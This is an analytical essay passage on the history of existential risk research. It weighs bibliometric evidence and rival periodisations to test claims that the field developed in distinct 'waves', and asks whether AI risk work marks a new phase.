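Rapid growth makes the test harder. The rise from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to 150 in 2023 is a growth rate of

15^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 23% a year

At that rate, output doubles every three and a third years, so about half of the field's literature is newer than that. Newcomers will therefore write a large share of the papers at any time, whether or not the field has changed direction.

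A falling share can mislead as well. Suppose one approach accounts for 8 of 10 papers in 2010 and 60 of 150 in 2023. Its share has halved, from 80% to 40%, but the number of papers using it each year has grown more than sevenfold.

### What 3,437 documents show

Jehn and colleagues provide the best data for such a test, though they collected it for a different purpose. They downloaded their 3,437 documents in July 2024 and grouped them by "bibliographic coupling", which treats two documents as similar if their reference lists overlap. They then read titles and abstracts to name each group. Ten relevant groups remained: foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology.

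The governance cluster and the foundations cluster, which contains general works on definitions and methods, were most dominant between 2000 and 2010. Since then, documents have been spread more evenly across clusters, in fairly stable proportions. The main changes were a steady decline in governance's share, the appearance of the food cluster in 2015, and a jump in work on pandemics in 2020, when total output fell.

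The field appears to have broadened once, and its clusters then grew in parallel. The proportions show no boundary between a second wave and a third that would suggest three phases. Even the early dominance of two clusters is weak evidence of a phase, because when a field produces ten documents a year, one extra paper can change a cluster's share by almost ten percentage points. Jehn and colleagues add that other young fields diversify in the same way, such as research on degrowth (deliberately shrinking the economy).

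The references also suggest continuity. The foundations cluster contains Bostrom's papers of 2002, 2003 and 2013, Baum and Handoh's work on planetary boundaries, and Avin and colleagues' map of failing systems. Beard and Torres describe the last two as early examples of third-wave thinking, yet these works share enough sources with Bostrom's papers to fall into the same cluster. Papers in most of the newer clusters also cite the foundational works, probably for their definitions.

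Transhumanism also persisted. It has its own cluster, which includes a 2024 proposal for artificial intelligences that could keep promoting moral value if humanity died out. The cluster contains many irrelevant documents, though, so its size is a poor measure of how much work there is on transhumanism.

The food cluster, which studies how to feed people if sunlight or the power grid fails, is the clearest case of a new line of research. It grew from two papers published in 2015, and a small group of authors wrote most of what followed. Its date and subject both fit the third wave, but one of the two founding papers compared emergency foods by cost-effectiveness, which is typical of the prioritisation approach.

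The data are less informative about people, because Jehn and colleagues counted authors' publications without tracing when each author entered or left the field. They found that about 75% of authors were men and that researchers in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of the publications. If the third wave brought in new kinds of people, they differed from earlier researchers more in discipline than in sex or country.

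### Why topics are a poor guide to methods

Two documents can share a topic and most of their references but use opposite methods. For example, one paper on volcanic eruptions and harvests might multiply probabilities to find the cost of each life saved, while another maps how export bans spread. If both cite the same thirty studies of volcanoes and crops, the software would group them together. The food cluster mixes approaches in this way, with Ord's ranking of risks in *The Precipice* alongside Mani, Tzachor and Cole's paper on pinch points.

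Two researchers might both use expected value but share hardly any sources, if one studies asteroids and the other AI. Topics can also change without a change of approach. Work on pandemics jumped in 2020 following Covid-19, and researchers could study the disease with the methods they already used.

Another difficulty is that the software divides the strength of the link created by a shared reference by the number of documents that cite that reference. If 200 documents cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, it adds only 1/200 to the link between any two of them, while a study that four documents cite adds 1/4. This stops famous works from dominating the map, but it also means that the clusters understate how much the whole field has in common.

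Another step in the analysis may hide real breaks between phases. Jehn and colleagues first set aside roughly half of their documents because these shared too few references with the main group. Many were irrelevant, but papers from a new phase would also have unfamiliar references. When the researchers checked the rejected documents by hand, they found Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative risk from AI and several critiques of the field, including Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk*. These are among the works that someone arguing for distinct phases would most want to include.

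A more direct test would be to take a random sample of papers from each year and have several readers, who don't know the publication dates, record whether each paper defines outcomes, ranks priorities or models systems. Jehn and colleagues did not count papers by method, but their summary of the field's history gives slight evidence that the approaches overlapped. They say that early work assessed each large hazard separately, and that *The Precipice* is one of the clearest descriptions of that approach. Ord published it in 2020, two years after Avin and colleagues had set out the systems alternative.

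People who took part in the supposed turn to systems did not describe it as a replacement for earlier work. The papers on boring apocalypses and on classifying failures both appeared in a special issue that grew out of the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. In their introduction to the issue, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh said the field needed work on both sudden disasters and slow or cascading ones, and that attention to different kinds of risk need not be "a zero-sum game".

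The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the wave account, in which the main approaches became prominent at different times and researchers kept using all of them. Because of this overlap, it is misleading to call a period of the field's history a "wave", though the word reasonably describes the arrival of an approach.

### Where others draw the lines

If the boundaries were obvious, people who know the field would put them in the same places. They agree about only one of them.

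| | Bostrom's 2002 paper | Bayesian reasoning | Effective altruism | Systems research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard and Torres | First wave | Second wave | Second wave | Third wave |
| Beard, writing alone | First wave | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
| Sundaram and Mani | Second wave | Not placed | Second wave | Third wave |

Sundaram and Mani say they follow Beard and Torres and cite the 2020 version of the history, but its abstract already puts the transhumanist work first. Sundaram and Mani seem to have counted the concerned scientists as the first wave and merged the next two. This is probably a misreading, but an understandable one, because Bostrom and the effective altruists were both interested in maximising future value and soon had many researchers in common.

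Beard's 2023 summary also describes the second wave differently. It says second-wave researchers have "a far weaker set of assumptions" than the first wave, and want to reach a wider audience and identify the most urgent work. It does not mention expected value, which is central to the earlier account. Even Beard, who helped distinguish the first two waves, therefore does not describe the difference between them consistently.

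All three versions treat systems research as a separate wave. Their agreement is less persuasive because Beard, Sundaram and Mani all worked at the Cambridge centre, which produced much of that research. The systems approach was new to this field, but *The Limits to Growth* shows that it already existed elsewhere.

### Longer histories

Other histories cover centuries and divide them by what people believed, not by how researchers worked. In Salon's *We’re all gonna die!* (2023), Torres describes a series of "existential moods", separated by four ruptures in Western thinking about extinction:

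1. **From the 1850s.** Religion lost some of its hold on educated people, and physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics, which implied that the sun would eventually burn out. Human extinction now seemed possible, and in the very long run certain.
2. **The mid-1950s.** Tests of hydrogen bombs spread radioactive particles around the world. People began to fear that humanity could destroy itself at any time.
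3. **The 1980s and early 1990s.** Scientists found evidence that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. Most had previously believed that natural disasters were always local.
4. **The present mood.** Many people have come to expect that the twenty-first century will be even more dangerous than the twentieth, largely because of climate change and AI.

All three of Beard and Torres's waves seem to fall within the latest mood. The two schemes are compatible because a mood is a widely shared belief about what could kill everyone, while a wave is a way of doing research. Torres (2024) devotes a whole part of *Human Extinction* to the moods.

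The asteroid rupture has better evidence behind it than any of the waves. Palaeontologists were very sceptical when the impact hypothesis appeared in 1980, but the identification of a huge crater in Mexico ten years later changed the scientific consensus almost at once. The other ruptures are less sharp. Torres says that before the bomb test of 1954 almost nobody worried that humanity would soon destroy itself, but Winston Churchill had published an article called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" in 1924. Even in this scheme, new fears mostly joined the old ones rather than replacing them. For example, physicists still expect the universe to run down, though over trillions of years.

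Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, starts earlier and describes a more gradual change. He argues in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that the idea of human extinction is only a few centuries old. People had long imagined the end of the world, but a religious apocalypse has a purpose and usually leads to another life, while extinction has no purpose and the universe continues without us.

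According to *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, Hear This Idea's summary of a podcast interview, earlier thinkers assumed that nothing of value could be lost for good. Aristotle thought that people had discovered and lost every art and science infinitely many times. Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants. If minds exist everywhere or always return, the end of humanity is not a great loss to the universe.

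Moynihan dates the first serious thinking about extinction to the eighteenth century, when three developments weakened that assumption. Geologists learned how much of the Earth's history had passed without people. Naturalists slowly accepted that many fossils came from extinct species. Thomas Bayes's work on probability later made it possible to estimate how likely events were that had never happened, as Ord does in *The Precipice*.

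This puts the beginning more than a century before Torres's first rupture. The two are partly dating different things, since Moynihan looks for when people could conceive of extinction, and Torres for when scientists widely accepted a way it could happen. Neither date shows that existential risk research itself went through phases after 2002.

### Participants as historians

Beard and Torres openly place themselves "squarely within the most recent paradigm", but that position still affects their history of the field. Their accounts of the novelists, the concerned scientists and the first two waves each close with limitations, such as that most people would find the first wave's goals absurd. Their account of the third wave closes with two lessons for the field to follow, though they admit along the way that the third wave's definitions are less precise and that Baum and Handoh's framework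 remains underdeveloped.

They also credit Torres with starting the study of "agential risk", or what kinds of people would destroy the world if they could. That may be accurate, but Torres is one of the historians and is therefore assessing the importance of their own contribution. Their history also leads up to the kind of research that both authors favoured.

They begin by hoping to show that the waves offer complementary perspectives on a common problem, but end by calling the two dominant paradigms "in many ways incompatible". Both can be true, because a funder can use a ranking and a map of failing systems together, as in the volcano example, but cannot both maximise future value and refuse to treat it as the goal.

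Taking part also has advantages, since an outsider who relied on journals would miss the field's forum posts and shared documents. The other historians are not much more detached. Sandberg worked at the Oxford institute and warns that the history "will not be unbiased, nor complete". Moynihan also worked with that institute, and told Hear This Idea that he wanted to find cases of clear progress to counter histories that use the past to discredit present beliefs. Torres presents many of the same discoveries as a series of traumas. Luke Kemp, who joined Cremer in criticising the field, co-wrote the bibliometric review.

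### A further phase after 2024?

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed "administrative headwinds" at Oxford in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

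That is the institute's own account, but it describes a dispute within a university, not the abandonment of its ideas. The work also continued elsewhere after the closure of the institute, which was the field's first. In 2026 Bostrom published on the timing of superintelligence, Ord was still discussing forecasts for AI, and MacAskill and Assadi thought maxipok important enough to argue against.

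The growth of research on AI is a better candidate for a new phase. Jehn and colleagues found that about a quarter of each year's publications focused on AI, and that it came up to some extent in nearly all the other clusters. They think attention to AI has grown. But their data end in July 2024 and leave out most technical work on AI safety, which researchers often publish on specialist forums.

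A more recent example, Jackson and colleagues' 2026 paper on modelling risks from AI, draws on five traditions: safety engineering, the study of catastrophic AI risk, cybersecurity, Bayesian networks, and rules that set limits on intolerable risks. Only the study of catastrophic AI risk comes mainly from the literature on existential risk. The intended users have also changed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, without defining the term.

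Much of this is less new than it looks, although new methods, new people and a new audience are what we would expect at the start of a phase. Engineers used fault trees in a large study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975, and Beard, Rowe and Fox discussed both fault trees and Bayesian networks in their 2020 review. Jackson and colleagues say that researchers are still building the combined method. They cover only the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and weapons, and some cases of lost control. Such work traces particular dangers from cause to harm, as the concerned scientists did, but with better tools.

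A field concentrated on AI would also contradict Beard and Torres's expectations. Their history stops in 2020, and they predicted more public attention, newly discovered dangers and a more varied group of researchers. Another possibility is that AI risk is becoming a separate field with its own experts and regulators, which would leave existential risk research smaller but otherwise little changed. Telling these possibilities apart would require extending the counts of papers, authors and methods to 2026, and without those counts there is little evidence for a fourth phase.
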